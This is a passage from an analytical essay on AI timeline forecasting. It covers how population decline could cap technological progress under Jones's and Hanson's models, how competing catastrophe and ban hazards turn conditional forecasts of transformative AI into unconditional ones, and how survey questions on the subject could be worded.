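N is the number of people looking for ideas, and α is a constant that sets how productive they are. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as much, and if it is lower, they find less than double. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as A grows. For simplicity, Jones assumes everyone both works and has ideas, so N is the whole population. It shrinks at a rate η per year, so after t years N = N₀ e^(−ηt), where N₀ is the initial population.

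Putting the second equation into the first and multiplying both sides by A^β gives

A^(β−1) Ȧ = α N₀^λ e^(−ληt).

The left side is the rate of change of A^β/β, so adding up both sides from the start to time t gives

(A_t^β − A₀^β)/β = (α N₀^λ/(λη)) (1 − e^(−ληt)).

Let g be the growth rate of ideas at the start, which is α N₀^λ A₀^(−β). Multiplying by β and dividing by A₀^β turns the last line into

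(A_t/A₀)^β = 1 + (βg/(λη)) (1 − e^(−ληt)).

As t grows, the final bracket approaches 1, and knowledge levels off at a finite multiple of its starting value:

A*/A₀ = (1 + βg/(λη))^(1/β).

With β = 3, λ = 1, initial growth of 1% a year and a population shrinking by 0.5% a year, technology eventually levels off at about 1.9 times its starting level (the cube root of 7). Half of the gain comes within about 85 years. A population decline of 0.5% a year corresponds to fertility of roughly 1.76 children per woman if generations are 30 years apart.

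The ceiling exists because a shrinking workforce does only a finite amount of research. If the number of researchers falls by 0.5% a year, their total future research equals 200 years of work by the initial workforce. Because new ideas keep getting harder to find, that work yields only as much progress as 65 years of growth at 1%. In the model, a constant population has no ceiling. Its knowledge grows more and more slowly but without limit, and would reach about three times the initial level after a thousand years.

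### How hard ideas are getting to find

Jones took his value of β from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compares research effort with results in many fields. The paper found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. An earlier version estimates that across the American economy, the growth produced by a given research effort has halved about every 13 years since 1930.

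Some economists dispute this reading, and an essay published by the OECD uses American corn to explain why. From 1980 to 2008, research effort was roughly constant and yields rose by a steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year. The growth rate fell from 1.5% to 1% a year only because yields had grown from 100 to 150 bushels. On one view, equal yearly gains from equal effort mean that ideas are not getting harder to find. This is the case β = 1 in Jones's equation, where there is still a ceiling, though a higher one.

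| What constant research effort produces | β | Ceiling if researchers decline 0.5% a year | Ceiling if they decline 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant percentage growth | 0 | 7.4 times | 2.7 times |
| Constant absolute gains | 1 | 3.0 times | 2.0 times |
| Slowing gains, as Jones assumes | 3 | 1.9 times | 1.6 times |

The dispute therefore affects how much progress is left, but in this model any steady decline in researchers eventually stops progress.

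### Whether TAI lies below the ceiling

Nobody knows how much knowledge TAI needs, and Jones's A measures productivity across the whole economy, which does not translate into any particular invention, so it is easier to count in years of progress. The ceiling of 1.9 allows 65 years' worth of progress at today's pace after the number of researchers starts to fall. If that decline starts in 2084, and growth stays at 1% until then, people will make about 58 years of progress before it and up to 65 years' worth after it.

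Most forecasts of advanced AI fall well inside those 123 years. Even the AI researchers' median date for machines that can do every occupation, 2116, was 90 years away in 2026. The 123-year figure is generous, because with β = 3, sustaining 1% growth until the peak would require the number of researchers to grow 3% a year. The best researchers are also often young, and births peaked in 2014, so the number of 30-year-olds may begin to fall in the 2040s.

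The economy-wide figure also understates how far computing could advance. In the earlier version of the Bloom study, β for chips is only 0.2 and density grows 35% a year. With these values and a 0.5% decline in researchers, Jones's formula gives a ceiling about 760,000 times the starting density. The physical limits of chips would presumably stop progress long before a shortage of engineers did. Money is the more likely obstacle, because a world with a shrinking population, like one rebuilding after a collapse, would have fewer customers to pay for chip plants.

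Transformative AI is more likely to be out of reach if it depends on discoveries outside computing, such as how brains learn from so few examples, because the easy discoveries there may already have been made.

### Hanson's innovation pause

The economist Robin Hanson reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler argument in *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He thinks innovation is roughly proportional to the size of the economy, so an economy that has shrunk to a tenth of its peak produces at most a tenth as many innovations a year. He concludes that innovation "grinds to a halt".

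One reader objected that progress only slows down, because people keep having ideas. Hanson answered that each year's activity becomes a vanishingly small fraction of all past activity. Both have a point, since a total can keep growing forever without passing a limit, as it does in Jones's model. The objection matters when only one more breakthrough is needed, because a slow search can still find it.

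In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, Hanson estimates how much innovation is left. An economy that doubled every D years and then starts halving every H years will produce a finite total from then on. If it had kept growing, it would have produced the same total in D × log₂(1 + H/D) years, or about 43 years for a doubling time of 24 years and a halving time of 60. Hanson adds the 30 years of growth he expects before the decline, for a total of about 73 years' worth of innovation. Halving times of 30 and 120 years give totals of 58 and 92 years.

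He expects innovation to resume only well after fertility rises again, "plausibly many centuries later". He makes an exception for cheap human-level AI, which could do the work of the missing people, but thinks it will be hard to build before the pause begins.

Hanson's estimate is sensitive to its starting date. If growth lasted until the UN's projected population peak in 2084, the range would be 86 to 120 years. He also leaves out changes in the share of the economy that goes into research. Another reader thought that better institutions could produce more innovation than today's world does, even with a tenth of its people.

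### More researchers, more children

Much of the world's research talent has gone unused. For Our Posterity quotes Jones asking how many gifted researchers the world has missed because China and India were poor and because women faced barriers to becoming inventors. In Jones's model, tripling the number of researchers would raise the ceiling from 1.9 to about 2.7, adding about 33 years of progress. The ceiling would remain because the larger workforce would still shrink.

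The countries with the most untapped talent will also shrink. The UN projects that China's population will fall from 1.4 billion to 633 million by 2100, according to AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024). India's population should peak at 1.7 billion in the 2060s and then fall by only 12%, EcoWatch reports.

Groups that have many children could eventually reverse the decline. *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* (Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues, 2022) shows that this is not guaranteed, because some of the children leave. If nobody joins from outside, a group shrinks whenever the average number of daughters per woman, multiplied by the share of daughters who keep to the group's ways, is below 1. A group with 1.2 daughters per woman that keeps 80% of them would shrink, because 1.2 × 0.8 is 0.96. Fertility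 is also falling in almost every high-fertility population the paper examines.

The condition can also fail by a wide margin. Jones mentions Israel's ultra-Orthodox community, where women have averaged more than seven children in recent decades. Such a group would shrink only if fewer than about 29% of its daughters stayed in it. But Geruso and Spears cite simulations in which a small high-fertility group takes about seven centuries to have a major effect on the world's population.

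Policies to raise birth rates have a poor record so far. Sweden spends twice as large a share of its income on family benefits as the United States, yet both countries had a fertility rate of 1.70 children per woman in 2019. Geruso and Spears (2026) find that payments to parents can raise births in a given year with little effect on how many children women have over their lives. In their 2025 book *After the Spike*, they argue that a stable population would be better than a shrinking one, but that "nobody yet knows" how to achieve it (quoted in a review by Morris). The book's publisher, Penguin, says depopulation would probably slow progress or even reverse it.

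Other economists, including Bloom, Kuhn and Prettner (2025), are less sure that the effect on progress would be bad. *The Debate over Falling Fertility* calls the outlook "rather ambiguous". Smaller families can spend more on each child's education, so a smaller population could have a larger share of people able to do research. A summary of Jones's work on Karnofsky's blog, Cold Takes, points out that this share cannot rise above 100%.

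### AI that does the research

The argument so far assumes that people produce the ideas. Jones names AI as a way his model could fail, and AI already does some research work. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, mention AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and language models that write code.

In Jones's equation, N can include research effort from both people and machines. If AI raised each researcher's output by 0.5% a year, it would cancel a 0.5% annual fall in their number, and the ceiling would disappear. This gain would have to be in addition to past gains from research tools, because the estimate of β already reflects decades of better instruments and computers. That is still a small gain for a technology improving as fast as AI.

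A single improvement, however large, raises the ceiling on technological progress but does not remove it. If AI did 95% of the work in every research project, each researcher could complete 20 times as many, and the ceiling would rise from 1.9 to about 4.9, equivalent to 160 years of progress at today's pace. The ceiling would remain because people would have to do the other 5%, and there would be fewer of them each year. It would disappear only if the human share of the work kept shrinking, or if there were enough AI systems that could do all of it.

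Jones and Tonetti model that last stretch of automation. They treat tasks as "weak links", so output depends heavily on whichever task goes worst, however good machines become at the others. If machines eventually perform every task, growth explodes. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls towards the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which they assume is 0.5% a year. If machines improve as they have in the private business sector as a whole, growth looks the same in both cases for the next 75 years, so no one could tell from early growth figures which case the world is in. The model also assumes that the population grows by 1% a year, so the results don't show what happens if the people doing the remaining tasks die out.

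AI that could do all of a scientist's work would meet Karnofsky's definition of TAI, at least if it caused a large enough change. Answering the worry that TAI will never arrive by pointing to full automation of research therefore assumes TAI. Weaker AI that exists today or soon will can fairly count as an answer, because it keeps research going for longer with fewer people and so leaves more time to build TAI.

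### The date of the peak against the date of TAI

Population decline can prevent transformative AI (TAI) only if TAI has not arrived by the time the decline begins to slow research. The UN projects that world population will peak in 2084, about 58 years after late 2026. If TAI has a constant hazard of 10% a year, the chance that it has not arrived by then is 0.3%. At 2% a year, the chance is 31%.

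AI research would continue after the population starts to decline in 2084. Suppose the TAI hazard then falls in proportion to the growth of knowledge. The progress remaining before knowledge reaches its ceiling, equal to 65 years at the earlier rate, would carry the same total hazard as 65 ordinary years, or 1.3 if the yearly hazard starts at 2%. If the stagnation is permanent, the chance that TAI still never arrives is e^(−1.3), or 27%. Multiplying this by the 31% chance that TAI has not arrived by 2084 gives about 9%. If the decline starts in the mid-2060s instead, the result is about 13%. With a yearly hazard of 10%, it is practically zero.

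These figures leave out any help from AI, so they are closer to an upper bound on the risk than a best estimate. They are also based on the assumption that the number of researchers falls when the population does. Training many more scientists would delay the date, and it would come sooner if rich countries did most of the research and their populations shrank first.

### Whether the stagnation would be permanent

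For the stagnation to last forever, fertility would have to stay below replacement in every group that survives. If the population shrank by 0.5% a year, it would take almost 2,800 years to fall from 10 billion to 10,000. In that time, a single group that kept averaging more than two children per woman could repopulate the world. Two million people growing at 1.5% a year would number eight billion in about 550 years. The recovery in the simulations that Geruso and Spears cite takes seven centuries, which is too slow to prevent a pause but is a good reason to expect the pause to end.

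Fertility might also recover more generally. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) describes a population that alternately falls and rises, because decline makes people poorer, so they give up less by having children and have more of them. But it predicts that the decline will continue. *Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2023) includes scenarios in which fertility returns to replacement or above, though this has not yet happened in any of the 27 countries.

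A population recovery might not restart progress. Some of today's high-fertility groups, such as the Amish, restrict modern technology, and their descendants would resume AI research only if they changed their views on technology. Jones shows that even a government choosing the best policy could act too late to reverse the decline. In his model, part of the value of an extra person is the ideas that person adds, and when there are already many ideas per remaining person, each newcomer adds proportionally less, so past a certain point the best policy is to let the population decline gradually. The model also leaves out the loss of existing knowledge, which would turn stagnation into regress.

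None of this makes a permanent halt likely, since the model's best policy is only what a planner would choose, and people have children for other reasons. A pause lasting centuries seems much more plausible, and by the exposure formula its main danger is that another catastrophe happens in the meantime. At the 0.07% a year that Ord's estimates imply for catastrophes not caused by AI, a 700-year pause would carry a 39% risk of one. For the forecaster with a 2% TAI hazard, 39% of the 9% adds about three percentage points to the probability that TAI is never built. This uses a rate estimated for today's world, and a smaller population might fight fewer wars and run fewer dangerous laboratories. It would also find some threats harder to stop. Geruso and Spears calculate that a 0.1% tax on 10 billion people would raise more money to deflect an asteroid than a 50% tax on 10 million equally rich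 people.

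## Turning a conditional forecast into an unconditional one

A long stagnation might add three percentage points to the chance that TAI is never built, but this adjustment applies only to forecasts that left stagnation out. Forecasts with a disruption clause exclude some competing events, but few forecasters list which ones. To make such a forecast unconditional, a reader has to work out which events the clause excluded, add them back as yearly hazards, and recalculate the chance that TAI comes first.

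### What the clause asked for

A forecast with a disruption clause can mean two different things. It may describe when TAI would arrive in a world where competing events cannot happen. This is the naive arrival curve, which Espuny-Pujol describes as a net probability for a hypothetical setting. Or the forecast may give the chance, in the actual world, that TAI has arrived by 2050, given that no competing event has come first by then.

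With the earlier hazards of 2% a year for TAI and 1% for competing events, the probability of TAI within 30 years is 45% in the imagined world without competing events. Out of 10,000 histories with both hazards, TAI comes first in 3,956 within 30 years, a competing event comes first in 1,978, and neither happens in 4,066. The other reading excludes the histories in which a competing event comes first, so its probability is 3,956 out of 8,022, or 49%. The unconditional probability is 3,956 out of 10,000, or 40%.

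The second reading gives the higher number because competing events remove more slow histories than fast ones. If TAI would have taken 80 years, a catastrophe has plenty of time to happen first, so TAI tends to arrive earlier in the histories that remain. A respondent could even take the clause to mean that no competing event ever comes first, which would make the answer 59%.

Each reading needs its own conversion. Under the first, the forecast gives the hazard of TAI directly, and the cumulative incidence formula does the rest. Under the second, let C(t) be the forecast for date t. The unconditional probability is

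F₁(t) = C(t) × (1 − F₂(t)),

where F₂(t) is still the chance that a competing event has come first. Among the histories that no competing event has cut short, a share 1 − C(t) is still waiting for TAI, and only those are exposed to the competing hazard h₂. So

1 − F₂(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h₂(u) [1 − C(u)] du).

In 2022 Samotsvety gave 81% "barring pre-TAI catastrophe" and 73% without that condition. The wording suits the second reading, under which a catastrophe comes first in 10% of histories. If the conditional curve has a constant hazard over the 78 years, the competing hazard is then about 0.27% a year. Under the first reading, the competing hazard is 0.37% a year and the chance that a catastrophe comes first is 13%. Both hazards are about four or five times Ord's estimate for causes other than AI, so part of the gap between the two forecasts probably comes from their different milestones.

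Some forecasts exclude far more than catastrophes. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project announced that its future forecasts would be conditional on progress going "as fast as is technically feasible". This condition excludes slowdowns caused by government intervention and, taken literally, by wars and investment slumps. The project also admitted that its earlier forecasts had been inconsistent on this point. Its documentation implied that they allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed there would be none.

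### From percentiles to yearly hazards

Lifland's December 2025 forecast is a good example because it has a long tail, with a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. These dates are for the Automated Coder, an easier milestone than TAI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines the Automated Coder as an AI that the leading AI company would value more for coding than all its human software engineers combined. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since*, from January 2026, Lifland put his median for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks at January 2035, two and a half years after his Automated Coder median. The example converts the Automated Coder dates first and then adds the extra wait. It treats the forecast as conditional in the first sense, which is a guess, given the project's admission.

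If the forecast probability rises from N(a) at date a to N(b) at date b, the constant hazard that would produce the rise is

h = ln[(1 − N(a))/(1 − N(b))]/(b − a).

This gives a hazard of ln(1/0.9)/1.5, or 7.0% a year, from the start of 2026 to mid-2027, 11.8% a year from then to mid-2032, and 3.1% a year from then to 2085. Lifland's three dates don't determine what happens after 2085, so the example keeps the hazard at 3.1%, which means an average further wait of about 33 years.

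The median wait in this forecast is six and a half years, but the average is 21 years. The average is the relevant figure here because the chance that a competing event comes first is roughly its hazard multiplied by the average wait.

Three percentiles only loosely constrain the average. The stretch from mid-2032 to 2085 contributes 13 of the 21 years if the hazard is constant, but a contribution of anywhere from 5 to 26 years would fit the same three dates. Also publishing the 75th percentile would narrow that range considerably.

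### Adding the permanent events, then the setbacks

The next table gives low, middle and high yearly hazards for permanent events. For extinction from causes other than AI, the low column uses the sum of the 2022 tournament's superforecaster estimates and the middle column uses the sum of its expert estimates. The collapse row assumes a 0.1% yearly chance of collapse, with recovery failing 2% of the time in the low column and 15% in the middle column. The high column uses Ord's 0.07% for both rows combined, because it already includes collapse without recovery.

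For AI short of TAI, the low and middle figures are the epidemic forecasts, assuming that one epidemic in a hundred is permanent. The high figure is the starting value from the earlier ten-year example, held constant. The ban row is the least well supported. Its low, middle and high cases assume a 0.1%, 0.5% and 0.5% yearly chance of an effective worldwide ban, and a 5%, 5% and 20% chance that the ban never lapses. At 0.5% a year, a ban comes before the Automated Coder in roughly one history in ten.

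| Permanent event | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from causes other than AI | 0.001% | 0.020% | 0.070% |
| Collapse without recovery | 0.002% | 0.015% | in the row above |
| Catastrophe from AI short of TAI | 0.003% | 0.015% | 0.100% |
| Worldwide ban that never lapses | 0.005% | 0.025% | 0.100% |
| Total per year | 0.011% | 0.075% | 0.270% |

In each stretch of the forecast, the total hazard of permanent events competes with the TAI hazard. In the middle column, the chance that neither has happened falls from 49.8% in mid-2032 to 9.6% in 2085, so the first of the two occurs in that stretch in 40.2% of histories. The hazards are 3.066% per year for TAI and 0.075% for permanent events. A permanent event therefore comes first in 0.075/(3.066 + 0.075), or 2.4%, of those histories, which is 0.96 percentage points. The other three stretches add 0.11, 0.25 and 0.23 points,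 for a total chance of 1.5% that a permanent event comes before TAI.

The calculation accounts for setbacks separately, using the earlier factor exp(−cD) for a delay of D years, where the permanent hazard c is the table's total. The table first adds the two and a half years from the Automated Coder to expert-level AI, then a one-in-three chance of a ten-year delay from a war or a slump. Finally, it adds worldwide bans that eventually end, with a 1% chance of lapsing each year. Only the other permanent events can happen while such a ban is in force, so the calculation leaves the ban row out of c for that step.

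| Running total of the chance that a permanent event comes first | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the Automated Coder | 0.23% | 1.5% | 5.3% |
| Before expert-level AI | 0.26% | 1.7% | 5.9% |
| With a possible ten-year setback | 0.30% | 2.0% | 6.7% |
| With bans that lapse | 0.31% | 2.4% | 7.8% |

The conversion hardly changes the dates people usually quote. Even in the high column, the chance of an Automated Coder by mid-2032 falls only from 50% to 49.6%, and the chance by 2085 from 90% to 87%. Using the second reading would also make little difference, raising the first row's high figure from 5.3% to 5.5%.

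Expert-level AI may not yet be TAI if the economy takes time to absorb it. A ten-year delay would add about 0.7 points to the middle column and 2.5 to the high one. These figures assume that today's permanent hazards stay the same after expert-level AI exists, which is doubtful because they could rise or fall.

### The slowest tenth

Lifland's forecast gives a 10% chance that the Automated Coder arrives after 2085. The average wait is about 92 years in those cases and about 13 years in the rest. The late cases account for 43% of the 1.5% in the middle column, and about the same share of the figures in the other two columns. Most of the catastrophes in the late cases would strike before 2085, while the technology was still a long way off.

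Such a tail also has to include any probability that the technology is impossible. If the last tenth of Lifland's forecast consisted entirely of worlds where nobody can ever build it, the never share for the Automated Coder would be about 11%, since those worlds would count in full whether or not a catastrophe struck them. He didn't say how much of that tenth is "never" and how much is late, and the split could change the never share by more than switching between the low and high hazards would.

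Population decline would begin to slow the growth of knowledge at about the same date. If knowledge after 2084 could advance only by the equivalent of 65 more ordinary years, the cumulative hazard of TAI over that period would be about 2, and about 14% of the remaining histories would never reach TAI. If the stagnation were permanent, this would add another 1.3 percentage points to the probability that TAI is never built.

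Forecasts have mostly moved earlier since December 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Lifland's median for the Automated Coder to mid-2030. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually everything will arrive before 2028, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Their main evidence was the evaluator METR's estimate that Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as before.

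A shorter median barely changes the never share if the tail stays where it was. Suppose a forecaster in December 2026 puts the 50% date at the start of 2028 and keeps the 90% date at 2085. With the middle hazards, the chance that a permanent event comes first is 1.4%, down from 1.5%. If the 90% date also moves to 2050, the chance falls to 0.6%. That forecast would be close to the view of Lifland's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo, who in December 2025 gave a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050.

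The main disagreement is whether the tail should shrink along with the median. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research. Getting from there to general superiority may depend on work outside the laboratory, such as collecting data in other fields, and METR's measurements do not bear on that. Anyone who finds this plausible has reason to accept the early dates for automated AI researchers but keep a long tail for TAI.

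Forecasters also use their own judgment to thicken the tails of a model's forecast. According to the AI Futures Project, its model gave Brendan Halstead about a 70% chance in August of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. If an Automated Coder takes another 50 years on average in the scenarios that miss 2035, his adjustment raises the share of scenarios in which it is never built from 0.6% to 1.0% under the middle hazards. This is a large change for what he presents as a correction for unknowns, so forecasters should think about the tail directly.

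### Allowing for dependence

The calculation so far uses the same permanent hazard in every history. If the hazard is higher in some kinds of world than in others, the simplest fix is to split the forecast into groups, give each group its own hazard and add up the results.

We can divide Lifland's forecast at its median. If the early half consists of racing worlds, where the permanent hazard is three times the middle value, the chance that a permanent event comes before the Automated Coder rises only from 1.5% to 1.8%, because the Automated Coder arrives in about three years on average in those worlds. If the late half has the tripled hazard instead, perhaps because those worlds are poor and badly governed and research also goes slowly in them, the chance rises to 4.2%.

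People who worry about dependence between TAI timelines and competing risks usually have the AI race in mind. The possibility that worlds where TAI comes late are also more fragile is a bigger source of error in estimates of the probability that TAI is never built. It is also harder to judge, because there is little evidence about whether a world that still lacks TAI in 2085 would be fragile or whether TAI would just have proved hard to build.

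### Mistakes that change the answer

One mistake is to subtract a risk that the forecaster had already counted. If the 40% from the first example were mistaken for a conditional forecast and converted again, it would become 35%. The same mistake is possible with Lifland's December forecast. He moved his model's median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for model errors and data shortages, which are not competing events. But if he also allowed for wars or regulation, adding setbacks to his forecast would count them twice. When possible, it is better to ask the forecaster which risks were included than to guess.

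Another mistake is to include risks that can arise only once TAI exists. Ord's total risk from all causes, 0.18% a year, gives a 3.7% chance of catastrophe before the Automated Coder when applied to Lifland's forecast. Excluding the risk from AI lowers this to 1.4%.

The largest error comes from treating a delay as prevention. For example, a war over Taiwan with a 10% chance per decade would come before the Automated Coder in 17% of histories. Entering it in the table as a permanent event would make it outweigh everything else, whereas entering it as a ten-year setback adds about 0.1 points under the middle hazards.

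The same calculation applies to deliberate slowing. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran a version of this proposal through the AI Futures Project's model of progress. In this model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by only about four months, because research continues with the best model already in use. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted delays it by 37 days. At a risk of 0.075% a year, a four-month delay adds less than 0.03 percentage points to the probability that transformative AI is never built. Forecasters should estimate the risk of a permanent ban in a separate row and not infer it from support for a pause.

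The high column probably also counts some futures twice, since the lasting tyrannies in Ord's figure might be the same ones that ban AI.

### Wording for a pair of questions

Much of this guesswork would be unnecessary if surveys asked for both forecasts. The second reading is the better one for the conditional question. It concerns the actual world, so respondents don't have to imagine how somebody abolished nuclear war, and a simple division connects its answer to the unconditional one. The wording could be:

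> Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. What is the probability that somebody has built it by the end of each of the years 2030, 2050, 2100 and 2200, allowing for wars, recessions and temporary bans as you expect them? Each probability is conditional on none of these four events happening before transformative AI by that date: (a) human extinction; (b) a collapse of civilization from which people never recover; (c) a permanent worldwide ban on advanced AI; (d) a permanent halt to technological progress for any other reason.

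The unconditional question would follow, with the same milestone and the same dates:

> Allowing for everything that could happen, including events (a) to (d), what is the probability that somebody has built transformative AI by the end of 2030, 2050, 2100 and 2200? What is the probability that anybody ever builds it? How would you divide the remaining probability, that nobody ever builds it, among these causes, according to which comes first: it is impossible or too difficult; extinction or unrecovered collapse in which AI plays no important part; extinction or unrecovered collapse that AI helps to cause before it is transformative; a ban that never ends; a permanent halt to progress; something else (what?)? You may use fractions of a percent.

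A researcher can check whether a respondent's answers are consistent. If the respondent gives 60% for 2050 in the conditional question and 57% in the unconditional one, she implies a 5% chance that one of the four events comes first by 2050, since 57/60 is 95%. If she assigns only 2% in total to those events as causes of "never", her answers conflict, and the researcher can show her the calculation and let her revise.

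Question order may affect the answers, as it probably did in the surveys of AI researchers, so half the respondents should see the unconditional question first. A small random group should see a list of causes that omits extinction, to test whether naming a cause makes people assign it a higher probability. These steps won't make respondents good at judging a 0.1% risk, but they would at least show which risks respondents had in mind.
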